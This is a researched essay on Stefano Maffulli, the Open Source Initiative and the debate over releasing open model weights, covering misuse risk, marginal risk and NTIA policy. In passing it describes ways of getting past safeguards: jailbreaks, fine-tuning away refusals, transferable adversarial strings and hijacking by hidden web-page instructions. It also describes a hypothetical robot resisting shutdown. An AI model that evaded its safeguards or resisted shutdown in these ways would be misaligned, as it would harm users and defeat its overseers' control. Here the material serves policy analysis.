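# Stefano Maffulli on open AI models, openness and safety risks

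## Open weights, misuse risk and OSI's first AI inquiry, 2021 to early 2023

Stefano Maffulli was the first executive director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit founded in 1998 that maintains the Open Source Definition for software. He held the post from September 2021 to October 2025, a period when governments began to debate whether the most capable AI models should be available for anyone to download. OSI had standing in that debate because much of the software world treats it as the final judge of what counts as open source, according to FOSS Force's report on his successor, *Duane O’Brien Takes OSI’s Hot Seat* (2026). Maffulli left to work on open source AI and data governance, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI charts next phase for the organization with executive director search* (2025).

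Maffulli came to AI from free software. When the Open Source Initiative (2021) announced his appointment, it introduced him as a co-founder of the Italian chapter of Free Software Foundation Europe, which he led from 2001 to 2007, and as an organiser of the developer community around OpenStack, an open source cloud project. He mentioned AI once in that announcement, in a list with mobile devices, cloud and blockchain. He said more about "limited-use" software, whose licences restrict what people may do with it, and counted it among the zombies climbing out of their 1990s graves. His dislike of use restrictions is therefore older than his interest in AI models. That interest began with copyright rather than misuse. He told Datanami's *Rethinking Open for AI* (2023) that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot made him see new copyright questions coming, and then a new kind of artifact for which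 he thought society quickly needed new laws and frameworks.

### What releasing a model's weights does

A neural network learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called model weights, until its outputs fit its training data. The weights determine how the finished model behaves. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets others send requests through an interface (an API). If the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight, even if the training data and code stay private.

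The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, keep a log, ban a customer or retire the model. It loses these powers once other people have copies on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, says that nobody can then recall the weights, and that users can get past the built-in safeguards by jailbreaking (writing prompts that get around a model's refusals) or by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and is the ordinary way to adapt a general model to a particular job. A hospital can use it to teach a model its own paperwork, and a fraudster can use the same process to remove the model's refusals, so a developer that releases the weights for the first purpose also makes the second possible.

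Releasing a model is also irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds one can still release it later.

None of this shows how much harm a given release would do. Estimating that means working out how much risk the release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible, which is usually called marginal risk. For example, a free model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if scammers can already rent a closed service that writes them equally well, but it adds more if that service refuses such requests and reports the people who make them. Marginal risk depends on the model, who might misuse it and what else is available at the time, so it can change from one year to the next.

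### "Deep Dive: AI" and the Leahy interview

OSI opened its first inquiry into AI, "Deep Dive: AI", in 2022. It began with a podcast, followed by four online panels in October and a written report. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive AI* page, the aim was to find out what people would accept as "open source" in an AI system, given that AI blurs the line between data and software. The inquiry did not start from misuse, and the dangers mentioned on that page are algorithms that decide who stays in jail or who gets a mortgage. GitHub, DataStax and Google sponsored the podcast. OSI told listeners that no sponsor could approve or veto the content, and that the speakers' views were their own.

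The question of dangerous releases came up most directly in an episode dated 30 August 2022 in the feed of the Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* (2022). Maffulli's guest was Connor Leahy, a founder of EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteer researchers who had built language models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 and given them away. Leahy had since started Conjecture, an AI safety company. In the transcript, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Maffulli observes that OpenAI keeps its models behind an API for safety reasons, adds "Or at least, that's the story", and asks why EleutherAI releases its own: "Are you not afraid?" The aside suggests some doubt about OpenAI's motives, but he was asking as an interviewer, so the question doesn't establish his own view.

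Leahy answered that one should of course be concerned, as much when a model is offered through an API as when it is published. He rejected the idea that scientists bear no responsibility for what others do with their work. He also denied that EleutherAI believed in releasing everything, and said he strongly disagreed with some loosely associated groups that did. EleutherAI claimed only that giving researchers these particular language models at that particular time did more good than withholding them. He said that if the group had obtained a model with a quadrillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), far more than any model yet built, it would not have released it, because nobody could know what it might do.

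His case for the models EleutherAI did release rested partly on marginal risk, though he did not use the term. He said 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper describing it, because everyone then knew that such a model could be built. He answered the worry about Russian disinformation by saying that if "a few hackers in a cave" could make these models, the Russian government certainly could. EleutherAI's models were also much smaller and weaker than GPT-3, and by then other groups had published models of GPT-3's size. He expected human-level AI quite soon and thought it would resemble the language models of the day, so he saw studying those models as urgent. Training a model was enormously expensive, but experimenting on a finished one was far cheaper, so a single group could pay for the training and many safety researchers could then study the result.

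The argument from Russia is convincing, but only for people who could have trained a model themselves. Earlier in the same conversation, Leahy had called computing power the biggest bottleneck and explained that EleutherAI got its own from a Google research programme and then from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted its hardware tested. He reckoned that two years before, only a few dozen people in the world really knew how to train such models. A petty spammer had neither the skill nor the machines, so a free download did change what they could do. Leahy more or less granted this, saying that people might use the models for spam or for something bad he had not thought of, and that some of the downstream effects of EleutherAI's work may not have been a good idea.

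Leahy was torn on the general question. He thought that most new technologies frighten people and then turn out well, and he was glad that the optimists had won the argument over electricity. Maffulli confirmed that there had been such a debate. But nuclear weapons use electricity too, and Leahy put them in a different class. He thought the optimists had a somewhat better case on the language models of 2022. But he also thought somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and he wanted its makers to be able to withhold it. Maffulli did not dispute this, and suggested that such a system might escape from a laboratory by accident, as the first internet worms did.

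Maffulli later asked what society should do to keep these systems from spinning out of control without stopping progress, adding, "We can't say, don't do AI anymore." Leahy agreed that a ban was neither feasible nor desirable. He said misuse was possible, but he worried far more about accidents, in which well-meaning people build a system that pursues its goal in ways nobody intended. He gave the example of a robot sent for coffee, which would resist being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. He said nobody knew how to build a machine that was indifferent to being shut down, and he guessed that about 200 people in the world were working on the problem.

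Maffulli summed this up as embedding safeguards in the machines, so that pulling the lever actually stops the system. Neither man went on to ask what would happen to such safeguards in an open-weight model, where anyone can try to remove them by fine-tuning. The omission may not matter much for accidents, because a well-meaning user has no reason to remove the safeguards, but it matters a great deal for deliberate misuse.

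AI safety sounded to Maffulli like security in software, which he said is always an afterthought because people see it as a net cost. Leahy welcomed the comparison and said security hackers were just the people he wished would work on AI. As for how a hacker should fix a bug inside a model, "Currently, we don't know," he said. "Someone should try."

That exchange shows where the analogy with open source software fails. Anyone can read an open source program's code, find the faulty line and submit a correction, but someone who downloaded a model's weights in 2022 could not tell which of them caused a fault. Leahy thought this would improve. He cited an MIT laboratory that had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and he said it was simply false that neural networks are unreadable black boxes. Such research needs access to a model's internals, which EleutherAI's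 releases had given to people who could never have afforded to train one. In his account, open weights had a real safety benefit, mostly because they let scientists study how models work, while repairs by the wider public were still a hope.

### Misuse in the other episodes and the panels

A week after the Leahy episode, OSI released an interview with David Gray Widder, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who had studied developers of deepfake software (programs that put one person's face or voice on another). According to OSI's episode notes, he distinguished harms that come from how a system is built from harms that come from how people use it. On his account, open source exposes the first kind to more scrutiny but leaves people less accountable for the second. For example, outsiders who can inspect a face-swapping program may find out why it works badly on dark skin,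 but they would have no bug to find if somebody used a flawless program to humiliate a former partner.

Maffulli chaired the October panels and said more in his own voice there than he had on the podcast. At the 13 October panel, which OSI published as *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, he told the story of "freedom zero", the free software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. He said the people who settled on it knew that their code could end up in a weapon, but decided that restrictions would slow computer science down "with very little possible advantages". He then asked Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face who had helped draft AI licences with use restrictions, whether researchers had considered that their fear of misuse might be slowing science in the same way. Muñoz Ferrandis did not answer the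 question and talked instead about the incentives in the EU's draft AI Act.

Maffulli was recounting what others had decided, and he did not say outright that AI should follow suit, but the way he told the story leaves little doubt that he sympathized with their decision. He did not discuss a weakness in the precedent. The judgment that restrictions bring little advantage was an estimate about 1980s software, and a model that could do much more harm in the wrong hands would need a new estimate. Leahy had made nearly the same point to him six weeks earlier, using the example of a nuclear weapon.

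Maffulli said he was scared that companies were deploying large systems nobody could explain or predict, without the basic tools one would expect in any engineered machine. He did not cite criminals with downloaded models as a fear. His guests worried about both too much control and too little. Kat Walsh, general counsel of Creative Commons, feared rules that only the largest companies could meet, though she also wanted control over the social outcomes. Luis Villa, a lawyer who had helped write several open source licences, wondered whether open development could produce AI trustworthy enough to release. He also said that licence terms work best against large organisations with legal departments and poorly against individual bad actors, which is a problem for anyone hoping to prevent misuse through licensing.

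Maffulli went further a week later, in a panel that the Open Source Initiative published as *Open Source software started in academic circles, and AI is not different*. He said the free software movement began when programs that researchers had shared became private, and that something similar was now happening to AI. As an example, he cited OpenAI's message that the model was too dangerous to touch and that outsiders could use it only through an API. He also recalled that people had learned to trust browsers and web servers by having "many eyes" look at the code. He asked what researchers would have to come up with before anyone could trust a model in that way, and treated the question as unsolved.

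Amy Heineike, an engineer who had built language software for businesses, said that developers fine-tune a large base model for many different uses, but nobody quite knows what the model has absorbed from its training data, and the wrong input may produce something ugly. Mark Surman, head of the Mozilla Foundation, said that in 2007 his organisation believed an open, decentralised web would be good largely because it was open. People then used it to do a lot of harm, partly, he thought, because the plan relied on openness alone, and ten years later Mozilla added human dignity and inclusion to its principles. He doubted that shared resources by themselves do anything to limit bad uses.

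Maffulli conceded that there were good reasons to pay attention to misuse. But he said that every barrier and every demand for permission also takes away some of the benefit of research, and that the challenge was to find the balance. This is the closest he came in the 2022 series to a general position on misuse. He acknowledged both the risk and the lost benefit, but gave no rule for weighing them and no example of a model that should stay closed.

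"It's all about the data," Maffulli wrote in *Want more AI?*, his newsletter to OSI's supporters after the panels. He said that small teams needed an easier way to assemble huge datasets and that there was too much dependence on proprietary software, but he did not mention misuse.

### The report of February 2023

The final report, which ran to 20 pages, came out in February 2023, a little later than planned. The Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* (2023) notice, on its home page that March, presented it as the complete summary of the podcasts and panels. Quoting guests in a summary does not make their views OSI policy, whether the view is Leahy's readiness to withhold a dangerous model or Villa's doubts about open development. The executive summary is better evidence of what Maffulli himself thought, since he signed it.

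OSI's report summed up its position on regulation as "Regulatory Guardrails, Not Roadblocks". OSI also asked whether limiting the use of AI would leave the technology in few hands, a worry similar to the one Kat Walsh had voiced in October. The slogan is easy to agree with, so it settles little. Leahy would see a rule that kept one exceptionally dangerous model from release as a guardrail, while anyone who holds to freedom zero would see it as a roadblock. Concentration is a serious concern, but it is a different harm from misuse. Limits might well entrench a handful of companies, and a particular set of weights might still be too dangerous to publish. Choosing between those harms would require some estimate of each model's marginal risk, of the kind Leahy had tried to give for his own.

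## The 2023 argument that openness makes AI safer, and its critics

In the autumn of 2023 Maffulli endorsed the claim that openness makes AI safer, a bolder claim than any in OSI's report. He signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* for OSI, 33rd on a list that grew to 1,821 names. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, organised the statement.

The letter has no date and mentions no event, but it almost certainly dates from 30 or 31 October 2023. Two of its signatories, Mark Surman of Mozilla and Camille François of Columbia University, wrote in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* on 7 November 2023 that they had signed it the week before. That was the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit, which ran from 1 to 2 November, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Mozilla's *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI*, a 2024 post, dates the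 letter to October.

Surman and François complained that the summit had started from fears about human survival and that people there had considered licensing large language models. They also thought some people were using those fears to propose shutting down open source AI. They were happier with President Biden's executive order of the same week, which required the Commerce Department to collect views on the risks and benefits of open weights.

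### The argument of the Joint Statement

The signatories conceded that malicious people can abuse openly available models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but said the same is true of proprietary technology. They argued that experience had shown "time and time again" that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They therefore thought it naive at best to believe that only tight proprietary control could protect society from large-scale harm. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation would concentrate power in few hands and hurt competition and innovation. They wanted investment in independent research, in tools for monitoring large AI systems, and in lower barriers for newcomers.

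The comparison with proprietary technology is fair, but it does little to support the signatories' argument, because they did not discuss the marginal risk of releasing any particular model. Their argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim about scrutiny. They gave no example, though they presumably had open source software in mind.

The letter was written for a coalition. Its signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama 2 model that July, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. They declared "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". Somebody could sign it and still want a particular model withheld, as Leahy had told Maffulli he would. Maffulli's signature shows that he endorsed the general claim, but not which models, if any, he would have wanted withheld.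 His newsletter to OSI's supporters three weeks later, *Open Source AI Definition* (2023), covered OSI's work on defining the term and did not mention the letter.

### The case for withholding some models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, agreed with much of this. They accepted that open source had so far brought large net benefits in software and in most AI development, and that the models of the day arguably could not yet cause the most extreme harms. But they worried that models likely to come soon might help people without expertise make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought the risks of publishing some of those models could outweigh the benefits, and recommended keeping them closed, at least at first. They thanked Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who signed Mozilla's letter, among others, for comments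 on the paper.

Seger and colleagues used "open-source" to mean any model whose architecture and weights anyone could download for free. They set licences aside and shared Villa's doubt that licences stop individual bad actors. OSI, by contrast, complained in its September newsletter, *Gearing up for fall with Deep Dive AI webinar series* (2023), that Meta had let people think Llama 2's licence was open source. In the same item, OSI credited Meta with lowering barriers to powerful AI systems, which was what worried Seger and colleagues.

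How easily users can remove a safeguard depends on where it is built in. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code, because the filter had been added to the program that ran the model. Creating new dangerous abilities takes more work, since someone has to collect suitable examples and fine-tune the model on them. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own interface can inspect those examples, but nobody does so when the work happens on a private machine. Fine-tuning is also not very expensive. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour.

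Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers had used Llama 2 and another open model to compute strings of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, made the model comply. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. Seger and colleagues counted this as a risk of openness. But it is also a good example of the scrutiny Mozilla's signatories wanted, since outside researchers used open weights to find a serious weakness in commercial products and made it public.

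### Following a flaw from discovery to repair

Openness helps people find flaws in both software and models. The difference comes afterwards, and an invented example makes it easier to see.

Suppose an open source web server has a flaw that lets strangers read customers' passwords. A programmer at another company reads the code, finds the faulty lines and reports them privately. The maintainers correct the lines, check that the server no longer leaks passwords, and publish a new version. Many machines install it automatically, but many others stay exposed. Seger and colleagues noted that people who build on open source software usually fail to apply patches, even where the licence requires it. Still, the owner of an old copy has good reason to update because her own business is at risk.

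The flaw could instead be in a chat model that anyone can download, where a certain string of characters makes the model write programs for breaking into company networks. An outsider would probably find the string sooner with the weights than without them, so openness helps find the flaw as much as it did with the server. But the developer has no faulty line of code to correct. It can train the model further on examples in which the model refuses, which may stop that string from working while others still work. Seger and colleagues expected such repairs to be slow and imperfect, partly because nobody understood well how advanced models work inside.

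The developer then posts the repaired model. A firm that uses the model for customer service will probably switch, though it will have to redo any fine-tuning. A criminal keeps the old version because he wants the flaw, and nobody can take it away from him. He may not even need the string, since he can fine-tune the refusals away. If the model had been closed, the developer could have replaced it on its own servers, and everyone would have lost access to the old version at once, unless somebody had stolen the weights.

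The software analogy therefore holds when a flaw harms whoever is running the model. If hidden instructions on a web page can hijack a firm's AI assistant, the firm wants the fix, much as the owner of the web server did. The analogy fails when the flaw endangers other people, because the person who would have to install the fix may be the one who benefits from the flaw. Seger and colleagues gave a milder example, in which people who make nude art with an image generator refuse an update that would stop them.

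None of this proves that publishing a given model helps attackers more than defenders, because that also depends on whether attackers could have got the same knowledge elsewhere and how many people will work on defences once the model is out. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative for this reason, and expected the balance to vary by model and application.

### What outside scrutiny still adds

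Much of the scrutiny argument still holds. Seger and colleagues thought openness was most useful for complicated safety problems, such as abilities discovered months after a model's release. Testers may need to fine-tune a model to find these abilities, and open weights let anyone try. Open weights also let scientists study a model's internals, the benefit Leahy had stressed. But in 2023 the methods for doing so did not yet work on the largest models, and some researchers outside the big companies lacked the computers to run them. Opening the most capable models would therefore have added little to that research at the time.

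Scrutiny of training data works more like scrutiny of software. VentureBeat's opinion piece *The open source AI debate* credits the openness of the image dataset LAION-5B with getting its creators to release a repaired version, Re-LAION-5B, after disturbing content came to light. Outsiders could inspect the data, and the creators could fix the problems that turned up. However, the repair doesn't change models already trained on the old data.

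Developers can also get some of this help without publishing weights. They can release a model in stages, give vetted researchers special access, or pay the public to report failures. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before OpenAI released it. But Seger and colleagues acknowledged that these substitutes have weaknesses. Meta limited the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but the weights leaked a week later. OpenAI's trial of rewards for reporting problems in ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions, which seemed to contain little that its own testers had missed. Developers that pick their own auditors can pick friendly ones, so Seger and colleagues wanted governments to consider compulsory audits for large and potentially dangerous models.

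Mozilla's signatories have the stronger argument on that last point. A researcher who has downloaded the weights does not depend on the developer's goodwill and can publish whatever she finds. But the signatories wrongly treated access and scrutiny as the same thing. Scrutiny makes a model safer when somebody can act on the findings, but giving everybody access also gives it to people who will use the findings to do harm.

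### Maffulli on competition

The letter's warning about concentrated power comes closest to what Maffulli was already saying. In an interview with Mike Vizard in *AI Leadership Insights*, published by mid-September, he said small players should be able to enter the field, "rather than having only the large established conglomerates to rule it". He also said society needed enough transparency to understand and control what was happening. He thought accumulated data was probably the biggest advantage of large corporations. Meta could afford to license the copyrighted books in LLaMA's training data, he said, while nonprofits such as EleutherAI that used the same dataset could not.

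Later that month he told Datanami that "the biggest threat" was the lack of a diverse set of players. He was discussing copyright and data rules, not limits on model weights. He thought it fair for artists to want a say over the use of their work, but he expected stricter rules to make training data harder to get and to entrench OpenAI, Google and Meta, which already had plenty of it. He did not compare this danger with misuse, so the remark doesn't show which he considered worse.

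The competition argument partly applies to weights. A small company that cannot afford to train a model can adapt a free one, and would otherwise have to rent one from a much larger company. But Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million, so releasing weights spreads the ability to adapt such models much further than the ability to build them. Mike Nolan, a guest in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 webinars, went further and said that open source guarantees neither democratization nor meaningful competition in AI, according to OSI's summary. Surman and François also admitted that open source "can be twisted to further consolidate power".

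In mid-2023, Maffulli signed an OSI newsletter, *Now is the time to define Open Source AI*, that promoted an article describing two paths for AI, one where highly regulated proprietary models prevail and one where open source dominates. These two paths leave out the one Seger and colleagues recommended, in which governments restrict the release of a few very capable models and leave most open development alone.

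### Maffulli on harmful uses

Maffulli said less about misuse, though he did not deny it. In a speech earlier that year, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published as *The importance of Open Source AI and the challenges of liberating data* (2023), he called AI "useful, dangerous" and asked how to protect the public from abuse and mass disinformation. He answered, "My bet is that already we have all the laws we need." He listed laws on discrimination, labour, privacy, accessibility and defamation, and said legislators could amend them where AI opened gaps. In his conference notes, OSI's *Things I learned at Brussels to the Bay*, he similarly called "brilliant" a proposal by the Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson to go through existing laws one by one and see which AI uses they fail to cover.

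This is a sensible way to deal with a bank whose model discriminates against borrowers, since the authorities can find the bank and take legal action against it. It is much less convincing for an anonymous person with a downloaded model, whom the authorities may never find. For the most extreme harms, prosecution would also come too late.

His July essay, *Thought Leadership* (2023), addressed the difficulty more directly. It appeared in *State of Open* (2023), a report by OpenUK, a British group that promotes open technology. Maffulli wrote that developers were looking for licences that would limit harm while promoting innovation, and that OSI's consultation would consider ways to curb malicious applications. He acknowledged that concerns about privacy, surveillance and discrimination were in tension with some core principles of open source, and also mentioned the risks of deepfakes and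 misinformation. The tension is real, since freedom zero covers harmful uses too. Maffulli did not say how he would resolve it. He encouraged readers to think about updating their licences for AI, although in the speech he had said "We shouldn't really be thinking about writing AI licenses."

The same disagreement recurred in OSI's autumn webinars. One panel of guests discussed RAIL licences, which forbid particular uses of a model, and its organisers wrote in their proposal that openness "is not enough" when people use AI negligently or maliciously. According to OSI's summary, some of the guests argued that models with such restrictions should go by another name, such as "responsible source".

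By then Maffulli was already separating openness from safety in the Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s draft definition of Open Source AI. In his account of the year's work for OSI, *Closing the 2023 rounds of Deep Dive AI* (2023), he explained that he had removed loaded words such as "trustworthy", "reliable" and "fair" from the preamble, so that they remained only under "Out of scope". A system could therefore meet the draft definition and still be dangerous. That is compatible with the letter he signed that autumn only if the letter is read as making the modest claim that openness helps people find out whether a system is safe, rather than making it safe.

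## OSI's answer to proposed limits on open weights, 2024

The executive order that Surman and François had welcomed, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, soon gave OSI a chance to make its case to the US government. Section 4.6 called for a public consultation on open weights and then a report to the president with policy recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for both.

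The order covered "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model.

### What NTIA asked and what OSI answered

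In February 2024, NTIA published a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, with about forty questions. Several dealt with misuse. NTIA asked how states or private groups might use open weights to create security risks, and how those risks compared with the risks from closed models and ordinary software. It also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, whether some people should not have access, and whether the computing power used in training was a good basis for a threshold. Another question was how far policy on open source software was a useful guide. Commenters could choose which questions to answer. NTIA later counted 332 comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gave the figure as 362.

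*OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024) contains the full text of the Open Source Initiative's reply, dated 27 March 2024. Maffulli and OSI's US policy director, Deb Bryant, were the contacts for the letter, but OSI sent it as an institution, so it gives the position of the organisation he led, not necessarily in his own words. OSI twice called it essential that federal policymakers encourage Open Source AI models "to the greatest extent possible".

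Much of the letter was about software. OSI cited a Harvard working paper that valued open source software at $8.8 trillion and estimated that firms would need to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. It also cited a European study that put the EU economy's gain from about €1 billion of corporate investment in open source in 2018 at between €65 billion and €95 billion. These figures make it plausible that freely shared models would be valuable too, but they don't measure harm. Open source could be very beneficial overall even if a few models were too dangerous to publish.

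OSI called the software experience "highly relevant" to AI. It also explained that AI models are not just code, and that even the idea of modifying the source code "becomes fuzzy" when it is unclear whether the source is the weights, the training data or both. OSI concluded that AI needed its own definition of open source. It did not consider whether the risks of releasing a model might also differ from those of releasing software, although NTIA had asked about the analogy.

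NTIA was asking about any model with downloadable weights, whatever its licence, but OSI asked the government to encourage Open Source AI, a narrower category that it was still defining and expected to finalise in October. Llama 2 had downloadable weights, but its restrictive licence excluded it from OSI's category. This distinction gives no protection against misuse, because an Open Source AI model is at least as easy to download and modify as Llama 2.

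Near the end, OSI said openness makes it easier for regulators and journalists to audit AI systems, speeds up safety research, and lowers the barrier for startups and for communities that big companies may not serve. The claim about auditing is strong, and NTIA later agreed that access to weights is necessary for most useful testing, though not enough for the most thorough kind. The claim about market entry is weaker at the frontier, where the cost of data and computing remains a barrier. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, told a journalist that month that people needed to be "way more precise" about whether they wanted openness for safety, research or competition. OSI wanted openness for all three and did not discuss what to do when they conflict.

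OSI acknowledged that "openness does not automatically mean ethical, right or just", and described an ongoing tension between openness and safety. This is more careful than the claim in the 2023 Joint Statement that public access makes technology safer. But OSI did not use it to qualify its recommendation. It did not examine any specific way to misuse a model, or propose a threshold above which a developer should withhold one. A group of licensing experts can reasonably leave the study of biological weapons to others. That is harder to justify when the group asks for openness to the greatest extent possible, because policymakers then have to guess how much openness OSI thinks is possible.

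### How much evidence a restriction should need

Two days earlier OSI had signed a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), that discussed risk in more detail. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, organised it, and 23 organisations and 24 academics signed. The joint letter lists nearly the same benefits as OSI's own letter. OSI reused several sentences almost word for word, replacing "open models" with "Open Source AI systems", so its own letter adds little independent support to the joint one.

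The signatories conceded that "there are some situations where openness may exacerbate risks from AI". They wanted any policy to rest on clear evidence of marginal risk. For example, they said anyone claiming that open models make disinformation campaigns easier should compare them with DALL-E 3, a closed image generator, and with Photoshop. They cited research finding that the cost of producing false content is not what limits such campaigns. Mozilla (2024) quoted CDT's Kevin Bankston as saying that the benefits of open models over closed ones were rather clear, "while the risks compared to closed models aren't".

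Disinformation is a favourable example for open models, though. They look worse on another harm mentioned in NTIA's request, sexual images of real people made without their consent. In July, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reported that people were already using open models to make such images, as well as child sexual abuse material. They needed only a set of pictures to fine-tune the model on, whereas a closed model's provider can more easily block the requests. Closed models can also produce such images, and NTIA noted that one had made the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. Still, the marginal harm from open models had already occurred, and neither the joint letter nor OSI's mentioned it.

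The same example also supports the signatories' request that the government find better measures of risk than the computing power used in training. The image models used for this abuse had well under ten billion parameters, too few to meet the executive order's definition, so a rule aimed at the largest models would not have covered them.

The signatories preferred that existing law be enforced against particular harms, much as Maffulli had in 2023. In a footnote, they quoted Stanford researchers who thought the best place to stop misuse may be further downstream, such as screening customers who buy biological sequences. Screening is a serious answer to the fear of biological weapons, because an attacker needs materials as well as instructions. It works less well against a cyberattack, which doesn't require such materials.

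They also warned that restricting the publication of weights might be unconstitutional. Two US appeals courts had treated encryption source code as protected speech, although one later withdrew its opinion. The remaining precedent may not easily extend to weights, because the court reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a model's weights that way.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more cautious about openness. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, its analyst Caleb Withers (2024) acknowledged the usual benefits of open weights and added that customers can run the models without sending data to anyone else. But he explained that fine-tuning away a model's refusals is so cheap because the training that produces them had largely failed to remove the underlying abilities.

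Withers also described a route to misuse. He thought models were not yet good at sophisticated hacking partly because the most useful training material, such as working exploits and records of how people developed them, was mostly not public. A government that had its own collection could download an open model and fine-tune it on that material. The released model might still pass safety tests, because it would gain the dangerous ability only after someone added the missing data. This is a reason not to treat a clean test result as sufficient evidence of safety, though it doesn't show that any 2024 model was dangerous.

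Withers also suggested a rough rule. As long as the US was ahead, it might encourage the release of models near or slightly ahead of their Chinese equivalents and discourage the release of its most advanced ones. The rule was meant to protect a national lead, and a model whose release it encouraged could still help a criminal within the US. But it was specific enough for others to apply and criticise. The Future Society, a nonprofit working on AI governance, also asked for risk categories and thresholds, according to OSI's roundup of the comments. By contrast, the software company Databricks said developers should be free to release the weights of even frontier models.

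### NTIA's conclusion

NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government leave releases alone for now, monitor the risks and be ready to act. It judged that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet.

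NTIA adopted marginal risk as its framework, with three comparisons. A risk had to be greater for an open model than for a closed one. It also had to be greater than the risk from other technologies and from smaller AI models. And it had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from models people could already download, since nobody can take those back. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another one, a point advocates of openness sometimes leave out.

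NTIA acknowledged that waiting for evidence could mean learning that a model is dangerous only after its release, when a restriction would be of little use. It proposed monitoring closed models to reduce this risk. If open models usually match the best closed ones within months or years, testing the closed ones gives early warning of what the public will soon be able to download. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it.

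An appendix gave a sample threshold for restricting a hypothetical model that could help somebody build a weapon, based on how much training the person would need and how hard the materials would be to get. If an average adult could do it but only with materials from a heavily regulated supplier, NTIA's sample table pointed to restricting the model. If it took a specialised master's degree and materials that a specialty supplier sold without legal restrictions, officials could restrict either the model or the materials. If it took a specialised doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, they would do nothing. NTIA stressed that the table was only an illustration, but it shows that one can set conditions for withholding a model without opposing openness in general. OSI had not tried to set such conditions.

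In the short run, OSI got the result it wanted, and NTIA also wanted to support open models, for example through subsidies. But NTIA considered and did not choose the option closest to OSI's request, a policy of accepting or promoting openness, because it would have limited the government's ability to understand and respond to new risks. The decision against restrictions therefore depended on the evidence of mid-2024 and on the monitoring that was supposed to follow. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

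### "It's not our job"

In the same month as the two letters, Maffulli explained to a reporter why OSI did not want to judge how people use AI. According to MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can't agree on what open-source AI means*, he said the open source community had historically focused on letting people share software without friction and had avoided debates about what the software should be used for. "It's not our job," he said.

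In this remark Maffulli did not say that nobody should judge harmful uses, and in 2023 he had said that existing laws should deal with them. On this view OSI decides what counts as open source, and legislators and courts decide what people may do with it. That division is sensible for an organisation that writes definitions, but it fits less well with OSI's letter to NTIA. In the letter OSI recommended that the government encourage these systems as much as possible, and whether that policy is wise depends partly on what people will do with them.

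OSI's objection to use restrictions comes from the Open Source Definition, which forbids a licence to discriminate against persons, groups or "fields of endeavor". OSI said in its letter that such restrictions stop people from using tools in ways that would benefit society. They also create a practical problem when models are combined. If one developer forbids the use of its model for medical advice and another forbids any use by the police, a startup that combines the two models has to obey both rules, and so does everyone who builds on its work. Luis Villa, who had spoken on OSI's panels, told MIT Technology Review that a proliferation of incompatible "open-ish" licences could slow innovation and hurt smaller players.

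Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which a group of researchers introduced in 2022, take the opposite approach by prohibiting particular uses, and these prohibitions also bind anyone who adapts the model. Some RAIL licences add further restrictions and may allow only research. The open version, OpenRAIL, allows free access and commercial reuse apart from the forbidden uses, according to the Responsible AI Licenses FAQ. Danish Contractor, one of the creators, said that as a researcher he would hate people to use his work in harmful ways. He and his colleagues found that 28 per cent of the models on Hugging Face carried a RAIL licence. Google's terms for its Gemma models took a similar approach.

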